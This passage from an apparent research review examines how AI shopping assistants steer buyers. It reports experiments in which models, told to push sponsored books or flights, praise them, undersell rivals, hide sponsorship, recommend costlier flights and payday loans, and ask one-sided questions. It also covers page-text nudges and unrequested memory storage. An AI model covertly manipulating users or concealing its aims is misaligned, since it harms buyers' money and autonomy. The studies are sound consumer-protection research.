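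Kim and colleagues had participants arrange feeds for invented users to reduce the pressure to look good, but participants may still have chosen worthier reading for others than they would want for themselves. The comparison feed was also cruder than a real one, because it ranked posts by overall popularity and was not personalised.

A larger randomised experiment avoids both problems. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one algorithm to predict which articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They then randomly assigned new participants to receive a recommendation from one of the algorithms or a random article. Among the 2,504 people for whom the algorithms' recommendations differed, 52 percent accepted the "actual" recommendation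 and 40 percent the "ideal" one. People enjoyed the "actual" article more, by 4.02 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale. But those who read the "ideal" article felt more strongly that it had made them better off, by 3.91 to 3.20, and said they would pay 19 percent more for the service.

So a company that compared the two algorithms by clicks would choose the one that left its users feeling less well served. However, the payments were hypothetical, and each person read only one recommended article. Enjoyment is also a benefit, so the result doesn't prove that the "ideal" algorithm was better in every way. But it shows that an assistant could learn people's aspirations separately from their impulses if someone asked about both.

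Outside experiments, the meaning of a click is uncertain. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of records from a news app whose users had stated their interests. Those interests matched what people read only partly, though better than chance. A clicked article was on that day's list of recommendations only 11.3 percent of the time, compared with the 9.1 percent expected by chance. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headlines and notifications. An assistant that treated every click as approval of its recommendations would therefore count many choices that had little to do with them.

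### What it means for an agent to diverge from a person

In the lottery and Amazon experiments, divergence is a prediction error, because the agent picks something different from what the person picks. More informative choices or a better question could reduce such errors. The duplicate snowboard was a slightly different error, because the agent predicted the man's taste correctly but overlooked what he already owned.

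In the work by Matz and colleagues, divergence means a loss of variety or individuality. This loss appears only over many picks, so a test that scores each pick separately would miss it. Giving an agent more of a person's past choices might improve its match rate but make the loss worse.

The news experiments concern conflicts between people's choices and their own values, which better prediction of behaviour cannot fix. If the commuter has asked for help spending less but still buys every gadget on sale, an agent that matched her choices perfectly would keep buying gadgets for her.

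## Experiments in which assistants promote sponsored products to people

In the experiments described so far, nobody told the agents to favour a particular product, so their mistakes benefited no seller. To measure steering, researchers have to give an assistant a product to promote and count how many more people then choose it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this with 2,012 regular readers of e-books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026).

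### A bookshop with random sponsors

Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, priced from $2.99 to $10, and each picked one to receive after the study. One in five of the books they saw was sponsored, chosen at random. Salvi and colleagues compared five versions of the shop:

- Search: an ordinary search page put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- Chat placement: an assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
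- Persuasion: the assistant wrote the descriptions, under instructions to push people strongly toward the sponsored book and never to admit it.
- Labelled persuasion: the assistant pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- Hidden persuasion: the assistant also had to avoid suspicion, for instance by keeping all descriptions about equally long.

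Each assistant ran on one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2). After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. They then decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead, and decided again after learning which books were sponsored.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Kept the book | Kept it after debriefing |
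|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The search result was statistically indistinguishable from that, and chat placement did not differ significantly from search. The assistant's descriptions therefore made a large difference to these readers, while a place at the top of the list made little, unlike in Affonso's simulation with AI buyers. Under plain persuasion, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 48 percent with GPT-5.2 to 68 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, but no difference between models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

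Salvi and colleagues point out that people chose sponsored products nearly three times as often when an assistant tried to persuade them as when they used search. But the search page barely promoted anything, so this compares strong promotion with almost none. No group saw the assistant's one-sided descriptions on an ordinary search page, so the experiment can't show how much the conversation itself contributed. It also measures what an assistant can do for a seller when explicitly instructed to persuade, and a company might never give that instruction.

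### Praise for one book and faint praise for the rest

To find out how the models promoted the sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues had three newer AI models check every description in the persuasion groups for eleven tactics. They counted a tactic only if all three models found it. Under plain persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Links to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common, and claims about a book's reception that the catalogue could not confirm were 43 points more common. Demonstrably false praise was rare, and the difference was only 3 points.

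The models also made unsponsored books sound less appealing. They gave caveats and warnings 55 percentage points more often for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones, and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. When the models had to hide their aim, they used most of these tactics less, and the rate of sponsored choices exceeded chance by about half as much.

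Underselling the other books had the strongest link to readers choosing the sponsored one. Other things being equal, a conversation in which the assistant hedged about every book except the sponsored one was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one without that imbalance. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for links to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their tactics in response to each reader, and some readers may have been both easier to persuade and more likely to prompt a tactic. If the tactics did cause the choices, a check for false claims would miss much of the steering, such as an assistant selling the commuter a sponsored pair of headphones by calling a rival pair "decent, though not for everyone".

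### Who noticed, and whether labels helped

Only 22 percent of people in the plain persuasion group said they had noticed bias, but about 80 percent of the books those people named as promoted were sponsored. When people who noticed nothing are given a score of zero, average accuracy in naming sponsored books was 17.9 percent under plain persuasion, 9.5 percent under hidden persuasion and 35.1 percent with labels.

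The figure for labels is hard to interpret because the survey asked about "bias". Some people may have seen the labels but not considered openly sponsored recommendations biased, so the figure does not show that 60 percent overlooked the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but did not take them into account when judging the assistant's arguments. The models' tactics hardly changed in this group, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The coding instructions give the example "This book is sponsored because of its outstanding reception."

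With the label and warning together, people chose sponsored products 5.7 points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the label and warning may have helped somewhat. Even a fall of 15 points would have left sponsored choices far above the rate with search. This comparison is weaker than the others because Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version in February 2026, about three weeks after the unlabelled one.

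People who notice an assistant steering them may still be influenced by it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two products after talking to a GPT-4 shopping assistant that secretly favoured one of them. Switching which product the assistant favoured changed the choice of about 36 percent of participants. Sixty-one percent noticed the steering, perhaps because a preference is easier to spot with only two products. The steering had a significant effect even on those who noticed it, though the effect was somewhat larger on those who did not. The purchase was hypothetical, so participants risked no money by following the assistant.

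### Whether the persuaded readers lost anything

Persuaded readers kept their books at least as often as readers who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had truly convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the dollar instead. The sponsored book may have suited them as well as anything else on the list. But the assistant's praise may also have raised the value they placed on the book, in which case their decision to keep it partly reflects the same persuasion. Slovic's argument that people form preferences while choosing makes this plausible.

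Asking readers about their books after they had finished them would help separate these explanations. The researchers couldn't do this because they found after the study that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the retail price instead. Soon after reading the assistant's descriptions, participants had rated how well their book would suit them and how likely they were to read it, and these ratings differed little between groups.

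The dollar test is also a crude measure. In every group most people took the dollar, though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few people can have wanted their book very much. The rates also include people whose choice the assistant did not change. The margin of error allows for a drop of almost 5 points in the persuasion group compared with search. Because persuasion moved a net 39 people in every 100 to a sponsored book, a drop of up to 12 points among those people would also fit the data.

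After the debriefing, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. In the plain persuasion group, 26 people switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched from the dollar to the book. Some of those who gave up their book may have discounted the praise that had persuaded them, while others may have resented the manipulation and rejected a book they would have enjoyed. The fall was just as large in the labelled group, which had known about the sponsorship all along. Most people who had chosen to keep their book before the debriefing also kept it afterwards.

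Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were on average as suitable as the others, and only the promotion can explain why people chose them more often. This is strong evidence of steering but weak evidence about harm, because whether a reader lost out depends on how well she would have chosen without the promotion. Suppose the five books on her list would give her 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of enjoyment. If she would have found the best one by herself, an assistant that talks her into one of the other four leaves her 2.5 units worse off on average. If she would have picked blindly, she loses nothing on average by taking the sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues did not separately measure how well each book suited each reader, so they could not tell these cases apart.

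Real sponsors are not random. A seller may pay for promotion because its product satisfies most people who try it, or because the product is overpriced and leaves a large margin to spend on advertising. The experiment could not detect overpaying because the books cost participants nothing. If the commuter pays $40 more for headphones that are no better, she loses $40 even if she is pleased with them.

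### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

Assistants can also advertise to people who aren't shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each user's age, interests and personality from the conversation and worked suitable products into its answers. They had 179 people use the chatbot for about half an hour, with either no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a "Sponsored" link. One user asked for help with a cover letter and got a draft that mentioned using Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials.

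With GPT-4o, participants rated answers containing unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Some mistook product links for references. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings, but about half of the participants shown labels said they hadn't noticed them, and only four clicked on a label. About 18 people instead asked the chatbot about the ads, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. Participants were much more critical once the survey mentioned the ads, and 26 of them named manipulation as a drawback. Each group had only about 30 people, and Tang and colleagues did not measure purchases, so the study is better evidence that people overlook ads than that ads change what they buy.

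In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted ads at four positions in answers to 258 conversations and collected 18,576 human judgments of the results. People tended to dislike the positions where ads were easiest to notice. When the ad was labelled, their preference shifted toward the end of the answer. A company that followed its users' preferences would therefore tend to put labelled ads where they attract less attention.

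Disclosure can also reduce trust in the assistant. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising label on a product that users had asked for made the AI seem less neutral, and so less trustworthy. This gives companies a reason to make their labels hard to notice. But lower trust does not always reduce an assistant's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. A banner warning about this tendency slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it, but did not weaken its effect on them. A banner that said only that they were talking to an AI did not change their trust or their wish to return.

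More specific warnings have worked better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that flagged manipulative messages as they arrived, named the tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explained what hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less toward the AI's goal than those of people without the interface. A "Sponsored" label identifies the product but does not explain what the assistant is doing to sell it. However, the study measured beliefs, not purchases, and the researchers had set the hidden aim themselves, whereas a tool for commercial assistants would have to infer it.

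People may also be better at resisting persuasion if they understand how models learn to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who first played the part of a model in training had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded across three scenarios, one of them about a hotel. If half of the people who hadn't done this exercise were persuaded, about 37 percent of those who had would be.

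### Whether a profile makes promotion more effective

The bookshop assistants had only what readers typed in one session. An assistant with years of notes on a buyer could pick the sponsored product closest to her tastes, which might increase sales and also leave her with something that suits her. It could also pitch any sponsored product with reasons likely to appeal to her, which could lead her to buy products that don't suit her.

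No published experiment seems to have given a shopping assistant a profile built over many sessions and measured what people buy. The closest evidence is from Salvi and colleagues, who found only a correlation between appeals to a reader's stated tastes and choices of sponsored products. Tang and colleagues did build profiles, but within half an hour. No group in their study saw ads chosen without a profile, so the study can't show how much the profile added.

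Research on persuasion more generally gives mixed results on whether tailoring messages to individuals helps. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested ads tailored to openness and neuroticism on 400 people and found that AI-written ads did about as well as human-written ones. Both kinds were tailored, so the experiment did not show whether tailoring helps. In a second experiment with 800 people, the AI wrote ads that used general appeals such as authority and popularity, and people preferred them to human-written ads 59 percent of the time. An AI can evidently write effective ads without information about the individual. In earlier work that the paper reviews, messages matched to a person's psychology sometimes beat generic ones, but other experiments found only modest gains over a good generic message.

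An assistant may even be less convincing when it mentions what it has stored about a user. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the most persuasive version of an assistant used a neutral tone and did not mention the user's background. The paper suggests that some earlier studies attributed effects to personalisation that had other causes, because every conversation in them was personalised. But an assistant can use a profile without mentioning it. For example, it could leave out the headphones that the commuter would have preferred to the sponsored pair, without making a personal remark that might put her off.

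Repeated use could strengthen the effect, because a buyer may come to trust an assistant that has served her well, or weaken it, because she may learn to recognise its sales pitch. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found some evidence of learning. Over successive questions, people followed a deceptive AI less often but remained as willing to follow a truthful one. The questions were all part of a single experiment, which is very different from buying groceries through the same assistant for years.

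Researchers could study such long periods cheaply with simulated buyers, but these may react far more strongly than people do. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), personalised messages about the environment barely changed what real participants reported doing. On one measure of consumption, two kinds of simulated participants shifted about 8 and 15 times as much as the real participants.

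## Tests of AI models when the buyer's interest and the seller's conflict

Researchers can test whether a model will favour a seller without recruiting human buyers. They can give the model an instruction from a company, a request from a customer and a choice that cannot satisfy both. Salvi and colleagues instructed the assistants in their bookshop experiment to push sponsored books hard. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much milder instruction that left the models room to put the customer first.

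### A flight at twice the price

Wu and colleagues wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, for a travel assistant on a booking website. In it, they asked the model to "please prioritize" flights from three sponsoring airlines, picked at random. A customer then asked to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The options were two economy flights at similar times. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500 and the other between $500 and $699, so the customer would pay at least $500 more for the sponsored one.

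Eighteen of 23 models from seven developers recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time, Qwen3 Next 70 percent, GPT-5.1 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 28 percent.

This was one of seven types of conflict that Wu and colleagues derived from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation and from American law on deceptive advertising. They tested the first five with flights and the last two with other services.

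| Situation | What would benefit the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, the sponsored one more expensive | Recommending the expensive one | 18 of 23 did so more than half the time |
| The customer asks for another seller's product | Bringing up the sponsored one | All did so at least sometimes, GPT-5.1 in 81 to 94% of trials |
| The model describes both products | Lying about the sponsored one or flattering it | No false facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast flattered it about 95% of the time |
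| The model brings up a sponsored product | Hiding the sponsorship | 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored product has a drawback, here its price | Leaving the drawback out | 21% of the time on average, mostly weaker models |
| The model can do the task itself, here a maths problem | Sending the customer to a sponsor | All solved it, but Grok 4.1 Fast added an advertisement 47% of the time |
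| The sponsored service is probably harmful, here a payday loan | Recommending it anyway | Nine of ten did so at least 60% of the time |

A model that did well in one situation could do badly in another. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested a payday lender or described the sponsored flight in flattering terms. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it did not say the flight was sponsored at least 95 percent of the time. The customers had not asked about sponsorship and the system prompt did not mention disclosure, so a company could perhaps fix this by adding a sentence to the prompt. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service alongside a maths answer but often suggested payday lenders.

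### Richer customers got worse advice

The models were also given some information about each customer. Privileged customers included neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, while disadvantaged ones included fast-food and warehouse workers. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64 percent of privileged customers and 49 percent of disadvantaged ones. Letting the models reason before they answered raised the rate for privileged customers by 17.5 percentage points and had no clear effect for disadvantaged ones. Income may not explain the whole gap, because privileged customers mentioned concerts and holidays, while disadvantaged ones were mostly travelling for family or work emergencies.

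To separate the influences, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for the customer's wealth and the company's commission. They then fitted

log-odds of the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − expensive fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × expensive fare

where α is the model's general leaning toward the sponsor, β its sensitivity to what the extra cost means to this customer, and γ its sensitivity to what the company earns. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. Even so, when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21 percent of the time.

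Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern with OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. In the economic models of Hagiu and Jullien, a company steers buyers more when a store that suits them less pays it more. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not behave this way, so a company that wanted its assistant to would probably have to train it or give it clearer instructions.

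A preference profile often contains hints about income, and these results suggest that an assistant might use them to decide how far to favor a sponsor at the buyer's expense. If the commuter's notes include a recent raise, she could get worse advice on headphones than a student would.

### Whether the models only followed instructions

In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objects that the tests mainly show models following instructions, which is usually good. It adds that Wu and colleagues treat the cheapest flight as the best, though a wealthy traveller might gladly pay extra for Emirates.

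Both points have some merit. A human travel agent whose employer asked her to prioritise certain airlines would probably do so too. The flight results are therefore better evidence of what a company can get a model to do with one polite sentence than of what models do unprompted. Wu and colleagues accept that travellers care about more than price, although few would pay $500 more for a similar economy flight.

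The objection is weaker for the payday loans, where the system prompt instructed the model to promote two lenders only when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Some customers were a few hundred dollars short on rent, and others needed to buy insulin for a younger brother. To follow the instruction exactly, a model had to judge whether a very expensive loan would help. Claude Opus 4.5 evidently judged that it would not, but most of the other models named the lenders anyway.

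### One sentence from the customer

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 percent for the small Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message and left the company's instruction in place.

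| What the customer added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

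The paper's title attributes the improvement to the table, but the most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule worked almost as well without a table, and nobody tested a table without the rule. A criterion that leaves the model little to decide seems to help most. A traveller can easily state one when two flights are much alike, but the commuter can't when choosing headphones. She doesn't want the cheapest pair, and a model filling in a table would have to judge how comfortable each pair is over glasses. The test also gave the models both flights, whereas a real assistant might leave the better product out of its table.

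The payday-loan test included none of these requests. The ten models suggested a payday loan or named a lender in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues argue that people in financial distress are in no position to compare offers. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether asking for alternatives would have worked. Their count also included replies that warned against the loans, an error they estimated at below 2 percent after checking 30 replies by hand.

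The rates depend on how researchers score the replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time. With GPT-4o-mini judging the same replies, the rate was 71 percent. An early version of the replication produced a rate of 4.7 percent because the judging model used up its word limit on reasoning and never gave a verdict. The effect of the customer's requests is more certain, since the averages changed by less than five points whichever model did the judging. The wording of the company's instruction mattered much less. When Wu and colleagues tried two other phrasings of the instruction to favour sponsors, the results did not change significantly.

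### Telling the assistant whom it works for

A company can also tell a model whose interests to serve. When Maier and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45 to 26 percent. The rate was 35 percent when the model was told to weigh both sides equally and 47 percent when it was told to serve only the website. The request to favour sponsors stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model had to reconcile two instructions. The customer's own sentence about a table worked better than the company's instruction to put her first.

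Other models reacted less predictably. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the expensive flight more than 90 percent of the time, even when told to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recommended it much less often under every version of the instruction, including the one to serve only the company. A company that writes "act in the customer's interest" into its prompt therefore needs to check whether its model follows that instruction.

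In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied which party a shopping agent acts for and concluded that the assigned role itself produces sponsorship bias. They report this bias both for language models and for decision models, which pick from a fixed set of options without writing any text. If they are right, testing a model in one role may be a poor guide to how it behaves in another. For example, an assistant that treats sponsors neutrally in a buyer's own app could favour them on a retailer's website. Li (2026) builds on this study, among others, in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*.

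### Biases that nobody paid for

An agent that works only for the buyer can still favour some sellers for bad reasons. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings for items such as toothpaste and fitness watches. They asked agents to buy something that would suit a typical person. They changed positions, prices, ratings and labels at random so they could measure how each one affected the agent's choice.

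They modelled the chance that an agent buys product j as

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

where U is a score that adds up the effects of the product's position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews, plus the appeal of the product itself. For GPT-4.1, a place in the top row added 1.045 to the score and a place in the left column added 1.122. With eight identical products, these estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would buy the one at the top left about 37 percent of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4 percent. Without a position bias, each would have a 12.5 percent chance.

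Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured the top row but preferred the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour the right-hand side. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An unrelated model update could therefore change which headphones a buyer gets.

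In the more recent *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that agents inspect more listings than people do and are less affected by rank, although they tend to neglect the middle of a list. Rank influenced the final choice mainly when the agents used little reasoning. In Affonso's simulated marketplace, a platform profited because agents favoured the top of a list. The newer results give less reason to expect that harm, at least for buyers whose assistants reason more before choosing.

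Some of the agents' choices were plainly mistakes. When eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked a product with a rating 0.1 stars higher in 28.7 percent of trials, though a buyer learns little from a difference that small.

The agents were less likely to buy a product labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to buy one labelled "Overall Pick". The marketing blog Findcraft's *ai agents penalise sponsored content* reports that the "Overall Pick" label raised the chance of purchase from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. So models that favour sponsors when their operator asks them to may avoid sponsors when the only sign of payment is a label on the page. A platform that wanted to steer other companies' agents would do better to label its partners'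 products as recommended than as sponsored.

Sellers can also try to influence AI buying agents by rewriting their product pages. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model a product description and data on competitors' sales and asked it to improve the text. A single rewrite, with no change to the product, significantly raised its market share in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent.

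In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how much a single line of text can affect which product an agent chooses. Their software, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent sees it. The agent looked at two similar products in separate tabs and put one in the cart. In some trials, ABxLab added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or "This product is a limited edition". The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and also had 30 people choose between the same pairs.

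Among the people, viewing order changed the chance of choosing a product by 4 percentage points, a better rating changed it by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and the extra line by 9.9. Some of the changes among the agents exceeded 90 points.

These figures probably exaggerate how irrational the agents are. Thirty people have different tastes, which partly cancel out in an average, but a model set to answer consistently will make nearly the same choice every time. If it uses ratings to break ties, a tiny difference in rating can decide almost every trial. Some of the added lines also gave good reasons to choose or avoid a product, including free shipping, a two-for-one offer and a warning that the buyer could not return it.

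"Limited edition" doesn't describe quality, though, and other tests confirm that empty phrases can mislead agents. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) controlled how much better the best option was and found that such phrases on inferior options led models to pass over the best one. Extra reasoning changed which kinds of nudge worked on six leading models but did not make them immune, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026).

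### Steering through the question

A biased question is harder to spot than an expensive recommendation or an added line, which anyone who looks at the right page can see. Bhawalkar and colleagues describe how advertisers could bid for the questions an assistant asks, and Li examines how such a question could affect the buyer's final choice.

In Li's example, a shop sells two pairs of headphones with scores out of ten for three qualities. Pair A costs $103 and scores 9 for its strong point, which might be sound, 4 for comfort and 6 for battery life. Pair B costs $114 and scores 4, 10 and 6. Each simulated buyer gives the three qualities weights that add up to 1, and the value of a pair to her is

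utility = Σ (weight × score / 10) − (price − lowest price) / 400

A buyer who cares mostly about sound, with weights of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, values pair A at 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760. Another buyer has the weights for sound and comfort swapped.

| | Buyer who cares most about sound | Buyer who cares most about comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to "comfort or battery life?" | Comfort | Comfort |
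| Utility of pair A | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| Utility of pair B | 0.525 | 0.801 |

Suppose the maker of pair B pays the platform, and the assistant asks each buyer whether comfort or battery life matters more. The two pairs have equal battery life, so no answer can count in favour of pair A. Both buyers truthfully say "comfort". The recommender reasonably concludes that comfort is important and picks pair B for both. Pair B is the right choice for the buyer who cares most about comfort, but the other buyer loses 0.235, which in this formula is equivalent to paying $94 too much.

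The two transcripts contain the same products, question, answer and recommendation, so an auditor can't tell from them that one buyer lost out and the other got her best option. The buyers differ in how much they care about sound, which neither transcript shows. A check for lies or faulty reasoning would also find nothing wrong, because every statement is true and the recommendation follows from the answer.

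Li had an AI judge assess 20 conversations in which the assistant had deliberately asked a one-sided question. The judge rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with what the buyer had said, although five of them lowered the simulated buyer's utility by more than 0.05. When the judge was asked whether the question covered the main trade-off between the products, it flagged all 20. So an auditor who has the product data as well as the conversation can see that a question was one-sided. A one-sided question doesn't establish that the buyer lost anything or that the company meant to steer her, since any short conversation leaves something out.

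### A mild instruction and an explicit one

Li measured the effect with 40 simulated purchases of chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote one question for each buyer under three different instructions, and a separate recommender chose the product. The recommender had no information about which product was sponsored.

| Instruction for writing the question | Sponsored product chosen |
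|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's | 70% |

The explicit instruction left 12 of the 40 buyers worse off and none better off, and average utility fell by 0.055. The mild instruction changed no choices. GPT-6 Sol still asked about both products' strengths in 39 of the 40 cases.

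This result looks more reassuring than the flight tests, where a mild request swayed most models, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show whether models have improved or are just harder to bias when they ask questions. Wu and colleagues gave their request to the model that made the recommendation, while Li's request went only to the model that wrote the question, and it also told that model to stay helpful. GPT-6 Sol is also much newer than the models that recommended the flights.

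Li's experiment shows that a biased question can steer a purchase, but not how often this happens, because the only harmful instruction described the trick explicitly. The size of the loss is invented, as are the weights and the $400 in the formula. Every product category has two products with one strength each, whereas real headphones differ in many ways and real buyers may not have fixed weights. If buyers form their preferences when someone asks, as Slovic argues, a question about comfort might make them care more about comfort.

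A second question eliminated nearly all of the loss caused by the one-sided questions. Li calculated the largest loss a buyer could suffer given her answer, and asked a neutral question whenever that loss exceeded 0.05. This happened after 60 percent of the one-sided questions, and the follow-up reduced the average loss to 0.0008, the same as asking the neutral question at the start. A shop with a stake in the sale has little reason to ask the neutral question, so the buyer might have to bring up the missing quality herself.

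## What deployed assistants store about their users

In the tests with sponsored flights and one-sided questions, researchers chose what each assistant knew about its customer. Commercial assistants gather this information from conversations, and outsiders rarely see what they keep. Users can find out by requesting a copy of their personal data, which is a right under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT histories that 80 users obtained this way and donated.

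Dash and colleagues examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. The histories record each time ChatGPT added to its memory and the message just before it. They contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 for each of the 65. One reads "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation."

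The main findings rest on different methods, some of which the researchers checked against their own judgment.

| Finding | Method | Agreement with human coders |
|---|---|---|
| 96% of memories followed no request to remember | Keyword search | No check reported |
| 52% had psychological content | Classification by GPT-4o | 93% |
| 28% contained personal data | Classification by GPT-4o | 74% |
| 84% overlap with the user's history | Word matching | No check reported |
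| 77% stated or paraphrased something in the user's history | Rating by GPT-4o | 94% |

### Notes that nobody asked for

Dash and colleagues counted a memory as requested if the user's message contained a term such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 memories qualified. This keyword search would miss "keep in mind that I wear glasses" and would wrongly count "I can't remember the brand" as a request. The terms they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 people mostly used other languages.

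A larger study deals with the language problem and reaches almost the same figure. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to catch misspellings. They read 200 messages to decide how near a match had to be. A looser rule counted questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands, while a stricter one missed obvious typing errors. With the rule they chose, 95.36 percent of the updates were automatic.

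Both studies relied on keywords, so a few percent of the memories could be in the wrong group, but ChatGPT would still have saved the great majority of them without an explicit command. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details unprompted. But OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the same feature as relying on "strong cues" such as an instruction to remember a trip, and most of the cues must have been weaker than that.

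Users may still welcome a note they didn't ask for, since it saves them from repeating themselves. But they can only correct a bad note if they know about it, and when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the "memory updated" notice did not always appear.

### Desires, incomes and health

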